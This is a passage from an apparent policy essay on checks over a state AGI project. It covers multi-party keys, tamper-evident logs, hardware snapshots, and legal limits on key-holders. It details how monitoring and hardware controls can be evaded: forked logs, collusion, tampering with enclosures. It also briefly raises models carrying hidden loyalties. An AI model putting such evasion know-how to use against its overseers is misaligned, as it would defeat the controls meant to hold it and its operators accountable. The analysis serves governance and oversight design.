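Permissive action links, the nuclear locks that Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent for multi-party control, had a different purpose, as the original order shows. In June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to install the locks on all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands in Europe. An attached memo from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible aims:

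- to stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to any group or foreign power that seized it

None of these aims concerns a president who wants to use a weapon. Wiesner thought the last aim would require more work on weapons that destroy themselves if someone tries to bypass the lock, much as a flexHEG would disable a chip.

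One person with the right number could open the locks Wiesner described, and any level of command could hold that number. In an emergency, senior officials could even release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks. The people at the top of the chain of command could therefore tighten or loosen the control as they chose.

Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, recounts that the military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Congress pressed for more effective American control over the weapons in Europe and got the locks, but the executive kept the codes.

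The locks left the president's sole authority to order a launch intact. Military advisers can advise the president but must transmit the order (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024), and neither they nor Congress need to agree to it (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2020). A Pentagon handbook quoted by the Congressional Research Service says the command system should give the president the means to authorise nuclear use and should prevent "unauthorized or accidental use". A launch that the president orders against the wishes of Congress is still authorised in this sense.

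An oversight board would need a lock that the president can't open without asking someone else for the code. The same kind of device as a permissive action link could do this if different people held the codes. Permissive action links show that a government can put locks on dangerous equipment over its operators' objections, but they are no evidence that a president would accept a lock whose code Congress held.

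## Logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

Even if Congress held the codes that unlock a state AGI project's machines, it would still need records of what the project did once they were unlocked. The people who keep those records normally work for the executive. With a tamper-evident log, they could still write a false entry, but a check would reveal if they changed or removed a past one.

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

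The simplest design is a hash chain. Whenever somebody adds an entry, the software hashes it together with the previous result:

*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁, *X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and *C*ᵢ is the new hash. The latest hash therefore depends on every entry in the log. Suppose an auditor writes down the hash after entry 1,000, and somebody later edits entry 400. Every hash from the 400th onwards changes, so the 1,000th no longer matches the auditor's note.

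Checking one entry in a long hash chain is slow because an auditor has to work through all the later entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers the proof that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events. This proof could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but needed about 3 kilobytes with the paper's own design, a form of hash tree.

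A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines entries in pairs. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results two at a time, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, an auditor who has the root and entry 3 needs only three more hashes to check that the entry belongs:

1. The hash of entry 4, which the auditor combines with the hash of entry 3.
2. The hash covering entries 1 and 2, which gives a result for the first four entries.
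3. The hash covering entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, entry 3 was in the log. The auditor does not need to see any other entry.

Doubling the length of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A proof from a hash chain of the same length would take about half a million hashes on average, or 17 megabytes.

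An auditor can also use the tree to confirm that nobody has rewritten the log since the last visit. If the log had four entries then and has eight now, the auditor needs only the hash covering the four new ones. Combining it with the old root should give the new root. For a log of *n* entries, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the maximum size of this proof as log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 hashes for the log of 1,048,576 entries.

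Crosby and Wallach also describe how an auditor could request every entry of a certain kind and check that the list is complete. In their banking example, each entry records the value of a transaction, and each branch of the tree records the highest value beneath it. An auditor looking for large transactions can skip any branch whose maximum is too low. If the log recorded FLOP instead of dollars, an oversight board could get a complete list of the large training runs in the log without reading about the small ones. The list would be only as accurate as the FLOP figures entered in the log.

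Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core in 2009, and a project would start training runs far less often than that.

### Signed summaries and outside witnesses

The root changes with every new entry, so the log's operator periodically signs the current root and publishes it. Anyone who keeps a signed root can later prove that the operator vouched for that version of the log.

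Certificate Transparency uses the method to protect websites. A certificate links a site's name to a public key, and browsers use it to confirm that they have reached the real site. Someone with a false certificate could impersonate a bank, but public logs let the bank see every logged certificate in its name and object to any it did not request. The logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two such promises, which gives issuers a strong reason to use the logs.

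A signed summary does not stop an operator from keeping two logs. The executive could show one to a legislative committee and the other to its own auditors, and each would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log operator could do this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Readers can detect the deception by comparing the summaries they have received. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers share their summaries with one another, or that the operator publish them in a newspaper. A signed summary is short enough to print, so even an air-gapped project could publish one.

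Another solution is to use witnesses, outside parties that remember the last summary they signed. As Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness signs a new summary only after checking that the new log contains everything in the old one. One honest witness is enough to establish that a log has only grown. To prevent conflicting versions, readers can accept a summary only if at least *k* of *n* witnesses have signed it. For two conflicting versions to pass, the number of witnesses that sign both must be at least

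2*k* − *n*

With 15 witnesses and a threshold of ten signatures, two different versions of the log could both be accepted only if at least five witnesses broke the rules by signing both. With a threshold of seven, two separate groups could each sign a different version without any witness breaking the rules.

Transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world have installed 15 purpose-built witness devices. But one team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so users rely on one organisation's reputation. An oversight board would need witnesses from several organisations, preferably including some abroad.

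Newer logs have fixed some weaknesses of the original web system. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, their users check proof that an entry is in the log instead of accepting a promise to add it, and are better protected against conflicting versions of the log.

### What such a log proves

If the witnesses are honest, overseers can establish that an entry was in the log when the witnesses signed it, and that nobody has altered or removed the entry since. This prevents anyone from inventing an approval after a scandal and adding it to last year's records unnoticed.

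These checks do not show that an entry is true. If an official records a run of 10²⁷ FLOP as 10²⁵, the log will preserve the false figure. Witnesses would not notice, because they check only how the log has grown, not what the entries contain.

The log also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Overseers can find such a gap only by comparing the log with other evidence. For example, they would have reason to investigate if a data centre drew full power during a week when the log shows no work.

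The executive could also destroy the log. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records it holds, and recommend keeping copies elsewhere. Witnesses who kept only the signed summaries could prove that a log of 1,048,576 entries had existed, but could not recover any of them.

### Logging a secret programme

A state AGI project could publish commitments to its training records while keeping the records themselves secret. To make a commitment, an official adds a long random string to a document and publishes the hash of the two together. The string prevents outsiders from hashing likely documents, such as "approved" and "refused", to see which one matches. The official can later reveal the document and the string to a court or committee, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one to confirm that the document is the original.

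*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system of this kind for electronic surveillance in the United States. Judges can order technology companies to hand over a suspect's data, and often seal the orders so that the suspect does not find out. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget to lift them, and the public cannot request orders they do not know exist. Law enforcement can also abuse the secrecy. A Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

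In the proposed system, each party posts to a shared public log:

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it and the date when the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order to which a judge has committed.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
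4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the judge's commitment.

A prosecutor with a forged order could not produce a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. If linking a request to a particular judge would reveal too much, the agency can prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without identifying which one.

The judges can also publish national totals without disclosing their own figures. Each judge splits a figure into 12 secret shares and sends one to each regional appeals court, and the courts jointly compute the total. The individual figures stay secret as long as at least one court is honest.

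Frankle and colleagues tested the system on a computer with 16 processor cores, simulating up to 1,000 judges. The federal courts have about 900.

| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through the 12 courts | Less than 20 seconds |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges who all compute together | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Creating a zero-knowledge proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
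| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Checking that two commitments match | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that a commitment matches one of 1,000 others | About a third of a second |

More complicated statistics, such as the number of judges who issued more than ten orders for Google's data, took much longer to compute, but courts publish such figures only once or twice a year, so the delay would be acceptable. The test showed that the cryptography is fast enough, but it used random data and did not involve a real court. MIT News reported at the time that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges.

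Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, had already proposed using cryptography to hold secret legal processes to account. Frankle and colleagues suggest extending their system to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and has said that it cannot independently assess whether agencies obey its orders. They also suggest using it to audit secret defence and intelligence spending, with Congress among the auditors.

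A state AGI project resembles both cases. An oversight board could post a commitment to each approval, and the project could post a commitment to each training run with a proof that the run matched its approval.

But the surveillance system assumes that judges follow the procedure and that the agency and the company will usually expose each other's violations. If the two collude, they can post nothing, or post a consistent set of false entries, and the log will not show that they did. Frankle and colleagues then rely on a trial, where the judge should check the log before admitting the evidence. In a state AGI project, the agency that orders the work may also run the data centre, so no second party could expose it. The project's output may also never come before a judge.

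Someone must also be able to open the commitments. In the surveillance system, a judge keeps the order and the random string, so the court can reveal them without the agency's help. The oversight board could do the same for its own approvals, but only the project would hold the training records. If the project refused to produce one, a court would know that the record had existed but not what it contained. Frankle and colleagues mention an earlier wiretap design that avoids this problem by encrypting a copy of all intercepted data for courts and other auditors to read.

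### Snapshots of a training run

Officials have less opportunity to lie if the chips make the log entries themselves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes firmware that briefly pauses each chip at random moments. The firmware saves whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and records a hash of that part on the chip. An inspector can later read the hash and demand the matching weights from the owner.

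The owner must also provide a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector then checks whether this training would have produced the recorded weights. Repeating the entire run would take as much computation as the original, and the results might not match exactly because of small differences between runs. Shavit therefore proposes tests that need less computation, which researchers would still have to develop.

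Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a project has 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP of forbidden training. (This counts only the computation beyond the legal limit, because earlier snapshots would also fit a permitted run.) If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.8% chance of holding incriminating evidence. The chance that 60 inspections miss all of it is

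(1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 10%

Sixty inspections spread over the year would therefore have about a 90% chance of catching the project. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates that catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the same 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 60 would take about three weeks. That is too little time to be a good reason for refusing inspection. Secrecy is a better reason, but inspectors might not have to enter the data centre. The project could remove sensitive storage from the sampled servers and send the servers to a neutral site.

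These figures assume that inspectors can choose from all the project's chips, but some would be exempt because firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit therefore limits the guarantee to the chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor. Inspectors would also have to trust the company that wrote the firmware, which a powerful state might have persuaded to disable the logging.

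*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes similar snapshots, with the hashes stored in the guarantee processor's hardware. Auditors would also receive the code and data explaining how the model changed between snapshots. Skilled engineers might need a long time to confirm that nobody had designed the work to hide a violation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model inside the data centre could help review the logs without sending secrets out. In a state project, the board would have to make sure that this model had no hidden loyalty to the executive.

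Reading the logs only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, would protect secrets further, but misuse of AI can be harder to notice than a crash. If officials secretly used a model to plan the arrest of opposition leaders, outsiders might not recognise an incident until the arrests began.

Alternatively, regulators could receive the logs after a fixed delay. Auditors would then read them even if nobody suspected anything. But the delay has to be long enough to protect current research, and a log that opens after a year would be useless for stopping a five-month training run.

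### Fingerprints of finished models

Davidson and colleagues want the hash of a finished model's weights stored in several safe places. The hash serves as a fingerprint. If a board records it when testing a model in March, the board can check in June whether the government is still using that model. A log with outside witnesses would expose anyone who replaced both the model and its recorded hash.

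A hash can show that a model has changed, but not how much. A minor repair and a planted secret loyalty would both produce a completely different hash, so the board would have to review every update.

Auditors also need evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the model in use, not just to a file in storage. Attestation could provide this evidence. Shavit suggests that snapshots of a chip's memory could also identify a finished model while it answers requests.

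Apple already uses a transparency log for Private Cloud Compute, a commercial AI service that handles some requests from customers' devices on Apple's servers. Apple promised to publish the software for every version of the service and list it in an append-only log. Customers' devices send data only to servers that can attest to running listed software, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024). Outside researchers can check the published software against the log, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and 9to5Mac explain.

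Because the devices will not use unlisted software, this log is much more powerful than a record that somebody might read later. But Apple writes the device software that enforces this rule. In a state AGI project, the executive would probably supply both the servers and the computers that officials use to reach them. It also probably wouldn't publish its software for outsiders to examine.

### Reading the log and acting on it

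Once engineers have installed the hardware, chips can record hashes automatically and witnesses abroad can sign summaries without the executive's compliance. But auditors cannot tell from a hash what work was done. They need the original weights, code and data, which the chips' owner keeps in Shavit's design, in the flexHEG version, and in the 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues to hash all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The executive can refuse to hand over these originals, though it cannot substitute different data later.

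A log makes refusal more conspicuous because overseers can point to a particular entry and show that the project will not produce the data behind it. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt. The comparison works for a company, because a regulator can punish it for refusing, but an executive branch can say that the data is classified, and a court may accept this. Shavit's method also assumes a covert adversary, and an executive branch that openly refuses inspection is no longer covert.

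Even a reader with all the data needs a way to respond to what they find. Laurie and colleagues leave the response to a false certificate outside their design and expect people to use existing remedies, such as asking browser makers to stop trusting the issuer. Browser makers can do this without the issuer's consent, and it leaves the issuer with little to sell. Frankle and colleagues similarly leave punishment to the legal system. A legislative committee that finds a forbidden training run in the log has no remedy as direct as the browser makers'.

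Shavit describes one way to make the project depend on its log. After each snapshot, the chip would sign the hash and send it to a server that the overseers trust. It could not resume work until the server acknowledged the hash. If the executive cut the connection, its own training run would stop at the next snapshot. Air-gapped data centres could not send the hashes out, so Shavit suggests keeping them on the chips. The hashes would stay there until the executive let an inspector examine them.

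## Who holds the keys and whether the executive can command them

The case for technical constraints depends on key-holders whom the executive can neither command nor replace. Cryptography cannot give key-holders that independence, and a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made people who have it harder to find in the United States.

### Three keys out of five

Suppose five officials each hold a key to a state AGI project, and any three signatures approve a training run. The president wants to start a run that all five oppose. Forging their signatures is infeasible. But if the president can dismiss the officials and their keys pass to their successors, three compliant successors can approve the run, and the chips will accept their signatures because they are genuine.

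A dismissed official might refuse to hand over the signing device, and the chips would still accept its signatures. But the official would then be a private citizen blocking a government project without legal authority, and the executive could prosecute them for keeping the device.

The president may not need to dismiss anyone. The five-member board that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model can have up to three members from one party, so the president's allies could supply all three required signatures. If approval took four signatures, at least one would have to come from outside the party, but the president might then have to replace only that one person.

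Giving the keys to five different agencies does not help much if they all answer to the president. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. If one presidential order works on all of them or none, that chance is 10%. Aarne and Petrie see a similar problem in treaties, where a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives but would have reason to make them vote as a bloc.

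A 3-of-5 rule works only if the executive cannot obtain more than two of the keys. The table compares the main candidate keyholders under American law.

| Key-holder | How the executive could get past it | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent board | Dismiss its members | The Senate must confirm successors |
| Legislators | Challenge their role in court, withhold secret information, or rely on party loyalty | Voters choose them, and they have immunity for legislative acts |
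| Judges | Control the evidence they see, or ignore their rulings | Tenure for life |
| Chipmakers | Order them to cooperate, or threaten their contracts and export licences | They can sue, and foreign customers may punish them for giving in |
| Allied governments | Threaten trade or military support | The president has no legal authority over them |
| Private auditors | End their contracts, withdraw their security clearances, or prosecute them for revealing secrets | Their reputation and other clients |

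### Dismissing an independent board

When Hastings-Woodhouse proposed an oversight board in 2025, Congress could still try to protect the board's members by letting the president dismiss them only for a specific cause, such as neglect of duty.

The Supreme Court removed most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without giving any of the causes the law required. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the president must be able to remove at will officers who exercise executive power. It also overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions.

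On the same day, the Court upheld the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It relied on the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AGI board would not have such a tradition.

Giving the board keys could make its members easier to dismiss. A board that only gave advice would have a better claim to protection from dismissal, since the Court accepted that some offices carry no executive power. Lawyers for a board with keys could argue that it carries none either, because the ruling describes executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties, whereas the board would restrain part of the government. This argument seems weak, because a body that decides whether a government project may go ahead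 is directing the executive's own work.

The position of the board's staff is also uncertain, because the Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom someone else appointed. The ABA Journal reported that Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks the ruling could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. If the ruling does give the president that control, he or she could dismiss the technicians who look after the signing devices.

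Congress could still require a board to have a minimum number of members before it can act, or a supermajority for its decisions, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. The Senate could then leave the board unable to act by refusing to confirm the president's nominees, but only for as long as it is willing to refuse. Any chips that need fresh licences from the board would also stop.

Congress would be wise to include these rules in the law that creates the project. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, noted that presidents would probably veto later attempts to reduce their power, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

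The Slaughter case also shows how long a dismissed key-holder might wait for a ruling. The case lasted 15 months, even though the Supreme Court agreed to hear it before an appeals court had reviewed it (DLA Piper, 2026). In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Legislators and judges

A president cannot dismiss members of Congress, and the Constitution protects them from prosecution for their legislative acts. But the Constitution may prevent them from holding keys. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions by the authority running Washington's airports. Congress has to control the government by passing laws, and cannot give some of its members a continuing role in administration. Legislators who approved individual training runs would face the same objection.

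Congress has a stronger legal position when it holds records than when it holds keys. Its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, already examines federal programmes, so it could keep copies of the project's logs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the agency's head cannot exercise executive power because only Congress can remove that official, so the agency probably could not hold a key that permits training.

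Federal judges are probably the best-protected key-holders inside the United States because they have life tenure, and some of them already approve secret surveillance requests. The key would have to go to an ordinary federal judge, because the Slaughter decision left open whether the president can remove judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. Opponents could argue that approving training runs is a technical decision that courts should not make.

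A judge with a secure job still needs information, and the executive controls most of it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), still the leading case, the Supreme Court traced the president's control over classified information to the role of commander in chief and left courts little room to review security clearance denials. Members of Congress and federal judges do not need clearances, but their staff do, and the executive can still resist handing over particular documents. The executive could therefore leave a key-holder in office with a working key but without the information needed to judge what they are signing.

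The law could require key-holders to refuse whenever the evidence was incomplete, but a judge would still find it hard to refuse when officials said that lives depended on a document they could not show.

### Chipmakers and private auditors

A chipmaker signs the firmware that checks for licences, so it holds an important key even if nobody planned to give it one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper on AI regulation, notes that the supply of frontier chips depends essentially on Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacturing. The paper treats this as a problem for regulators, who need the companies' cooperation, but it also means that a hostile executive would need to pressure very few companies.

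Chipmakers already depend on the executive's goodwill. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China in return for permission to sell them. A company that needs such permission has a lot to lose by refusing to sign altered firmware.

The president might also try to use the Defense Production Act to make a chipmaker sign new firmware, arguing that signing is a service the government can require under a defence contract. The company could reply that a law for obtaining supplies does not override a safeguard Congress has ordered. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and legislators could use a renewal to exempt the project's safeguards.

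A similar dispute in 2016 ended without a clear answer. The FBI used a much older law to obtain a court order telling Apple to create software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

Companies can sometimes win quickly in court. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in less than eight weeks, and Truman returned the mills. But the steel companies were defending their own property. A chipmaker would risk its relationship with the government to defend a restriction on its own product, so it might not sue.

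Private auditors are weaker still, since the executive can end their contracts or their access to secret work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, an official with legal power to demand records. An inspector general would have more authority than a private auditor but little job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night.

### Allied governments

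Forethought's plan for a nine-country AGI project relies on key-holders whom an American president cannot dismiss or prosecute. It also considers how other founding countries could make the United States listen to these key-holders. Several are essential to producing advanced chips and could threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them. They could also ban their citizens from working on an American AI project. The plan recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States.

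This leverage is greatest before the project has its chips. If the United States broke the agreement after training a model, an embargo would limit its next data centre, but its existing chips would keep working for years. The allies also rely on American military protection. A president could threaten to withdraw it from a country that refused to sign, and a signature given under that threat would still be valid.

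Allied keys are probably most useful alongside domestic ones. Suppose three signatures are required, and the five keys belong to an independent board, a chipmaker, a federal judge and two allied governments. The president may be able to replace the board's members and pressure the chipmaker, but would still need a signature from the judge or an ally. However, the arrangement gives the two foreign governments considerable power over an American project, and Congress might refuse to create it for that reason.

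### Who can act in an emergency

Suppose a foreign state attacks the electricity grid, and the project has a new but unapproved model that could help repair it. If no one can reach the key-holders, the constraint blocks a response that almost everyone would support. An emergency key for the president would solve this problem, but the president could also use it when there was no attack. Requiring a declared emergency would hardly help, because the United States usually has dozens of national emergencies in force at once.

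Hastings-Woodhouse's design gives the president emergency power to halt training but not to resume it. This makes sense for accidents, because an unnecessary halt is usually easier to correct than an unsafe run. The design does not help when an emergency requires more use of AI.

Other designs are meant to keep existing systems running during a dispute, so that fewer emergencies require an override. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend expiring rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that chips which miss a compliance check lose some capabilities instead of shutting down. Either measure could keep an approved defence model working but would not release a new model that the key-holders had not yet approved.

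American surveillance law handles a similar dilemma by allowing action first and review afterwards. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance and then has seven days to apply to a judge. A seven-day exception might be tolerable for training, because 100,000 H100s could do less than half of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time before their licences ran out. But a week is long enough to copy a finished model or use it against political opponents, and a sudden attack is much more likely to require a finished model than a new training run.

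No design seems to remove the dilemma. If someone outside the executive holds the emergency key, such as a judge on call day and night, the executive has to persuade one more person before it can act. If the executive holds the key, oversight during an emergency again depends on the executive's honesty.

### Key-holders who abuse their power

Key-holders may themselves threaten democracy. Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but not a judge or a foreign government that prevents the president from using it well. The Slaughter decision rests partly on this concern, quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If a blocked training run left the country unable to defend itself, the president and the key-holders could each blame the other.

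Some treaty designs deliberately give foreign governments this kind of leverage. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system in which each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power. They would not expect states to use this veto regularly, but it would help states that had fallen behind demand that the leaders slow down or share their technology. This might prevent a war between rivals, but it would also let a foreign state demand concessions from an elected government in return for a signature.

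*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that better engineering alone cannot resolve such conflicts. It warns that established AI companies could capture central controls on computing, and that authoritarian governments could abuse them. It also notes that the comparison with nuclear inspectors is limited, because inspectors work with the consent of the states they inspect and cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely. Key-holders for AI chips would be able to switch off the chips remotely.

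Aarne and Petrie think requiring approval from a larger and more varied group protects better against politically motivated rules. It also slows decisions. Under a unanimity rule, the key-holder most willing to take risks determines how strict new restrictions can be, while the most cautious one decides whether a training run goes ahead. If a majority is enough, the majority can combine against the rest. In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, states might slow down a type of chip that mainly one rival uses.

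Open designs like flexHEG's address a different fear, that a foreign state or the chipmaker has hidden a back door in the hardware. But experts can miss subtle weaknesses even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and think such flaws might be even harder to find in physical defences. Rival groups could each supply a processor, with the chip locking if the processors' results differed, although this might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

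An open design also does not show how the key-holders use their power. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that key-holders should be able to prove which licences they have issued. Anyone can confirm that a licence exists by checking its signature, but it is harder to prove that nobody has secretly issued another one.

If designers use the chips only for verification, key-holders have no power to block work. They then cannot paralyse the government, but they also cannot stop a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie worry that if an agreement between states based on such verification ended suddenly, a very fast and dangerous race could start.

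*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes a compromise that needs no outside key-holder while it is in force. The owner of the chips commits them to a set of rules for a fixed period and cannot revoke the commitment. If a president bound the project for a year, neither the president nor a foreign government could change the rules during that year, but nobody could relax them in an emergency. The president would also have to choose to make the commitment and renew it, so oversight would depend on the executive again every year. If the president normally renewed early, a missed renewal would give overseers some warning before the rules lapsed.

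The flexHEG proposal's strongest protection against deadlock among the key-holders is to make the fallback rules for expired licences permanent, so that nobody could ever forbid the uses they allow. These rules could allow any work on a small enough group of chips, as well as the use of particular models that the authorities had already signed as safe. Hospitals and air defences could then keep using their approved models however long the key-holders disagreed.

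The baseline, like any permanent rule on the chips, would be hard to correct later, and people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its release. In a state AGI project, the executive would have a strong incentive to get its most capable models onto the permanent list, and could plausibly cite national defence. Suppose the board signed a military planning model as safe in March, and the president's staff used it in June to plan the arrest of opposition leaders. The model would keep running even if the board refused every new licence.

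## What physical control of the hardware does to these constraints

Even key-holders who always refuse to sign can restrain a state AGI project only while its chips still check for their signatures. The executive may own the building where those chips run, in which case it controls who enters and can have specialists work on the hardware for months. A company that tampered with its chips would risk inspection by a regulator with a warrant, but the executive can restrict inspection by classifying the whole site.

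Makers of security hardware usually assume that the owner wants it to work. A bank that buys a device to guard its cryptographic keys, for example, fears thieves or a dishonest employee. O'Gara and colleagues point out that rules on AI chips reverse this, because the user becomes a possible attacker. An executive that has publicly ordered its engineers to remove a constraint would fall under their hardest case, "openly adversarial".

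Physical control of the hardware threatens two assumptions behind the case for technical constraints. The first is that the executive cannot remove a constraint before others notice and can respond. The second is that the project cannot do its work on hardware that lacks the constraint.

### How strong the enclosures are

The four top-rated devices from IBM and Private Machines meet level 4 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost of defeating each additional device.

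Freeing 100,000 chips from their licences would cost the executive $100 million at $1,000 a chip, or $10 billion at $100,000 a chip. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could probably afford even the higher amount, so money alone is unlikely to stop the executive. The time, equipment and skilled staff needed for each chip matter more to overseers, and the flexHEG reports do not estimate those either.

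Makers of certified devices publish little about how their enclosures work. *Technical Options* explains that hardware security favours attackers more than cryptography does, so secrecy is common. FlexHEG, however, needs a published design that distrustful parties can check. Publishing the design probably does overseers little harm, because an executive's own agencies may have tested or commissioned the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument about overseeing chip production under a treaty. The main attackers would be the member states, which would know how the oversight worked anyway, so publishing the details mostly helps independent experts find weaknesses.

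Experts disagree widely about whether any hardware could enforce these constraints on someone who physically controls it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives a range of estimates for hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. The most optimistic is that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. The flexHEG designers are confident that some version is feasible, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that reaching a very high standard of physical security could take several years.

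A lack of testing may explain some of this disagreement. According to O'Gara and colleagues, engineers have not yet extensively tested existing protections on the kind of chip that trains AI. Much of the research concerns smart cards and other very low-power devices. The complexity of modern chips also makes it harder for attackers to find a particular security feature and for inspectors to find a hidden alteration.

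Enclosures that react to tampering will sometimes raise false alarms. If each of 100,000 enclosures raised one false alarm a century, the project would have about 1,000 a year. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the project would lose 1% of its chips a year to false alarms. Its engineers would have a legitimate reason to ask for less sensitive sensors, and an executive that wanted weaker enclosures could make the same request.

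### The case for settling for evidence

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware can be useful without being tamper-proof. It only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and well-funded criminal groups, while against states it has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The paper accepts that a state's laboratories could defeat individual chips, but considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to defeat thousands of them.

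This is a reasonable guess, but the paper gives no cost per chip to support it, and *Technical Options* is less confident. It predicts that a state that found a weakness in the hardware could systematically disable the mechanism on many chips. The number of chips would depend on how often the method worked, what equipment was available, and how long each chip took.

In the taxonomy, a compromised supply chain is the more serious threat from states, because one hidden weakness could affect an entire production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest several defences, including independent testing and shipping each customer a random mix of devices, so that nobody could steer a bad batch to a chosen buyer. Random shipping works best with many buyers. If a state AGI project bought most of the country's advanced chips, the bad batch would probably reach it anyway.

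Even clear evidence of tampering would not stop an executive that was already breaking the rules openly.

### What the manufacturers promise

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes how researchers with physical access to commercial confidential-computing hardware have broken its guarantees. The manufacturers reply that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) classes physical attacks as out of scope and says the company plans no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on Intel processors. However, in December 2025 AMD released updates for another problem that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. AMD released them as an extra precaution, while maintaining that it had not promised this protection.

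*Technical Options* noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version could resist sophisticated physical tampering either. The taxonomy cites a RAND report, which found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

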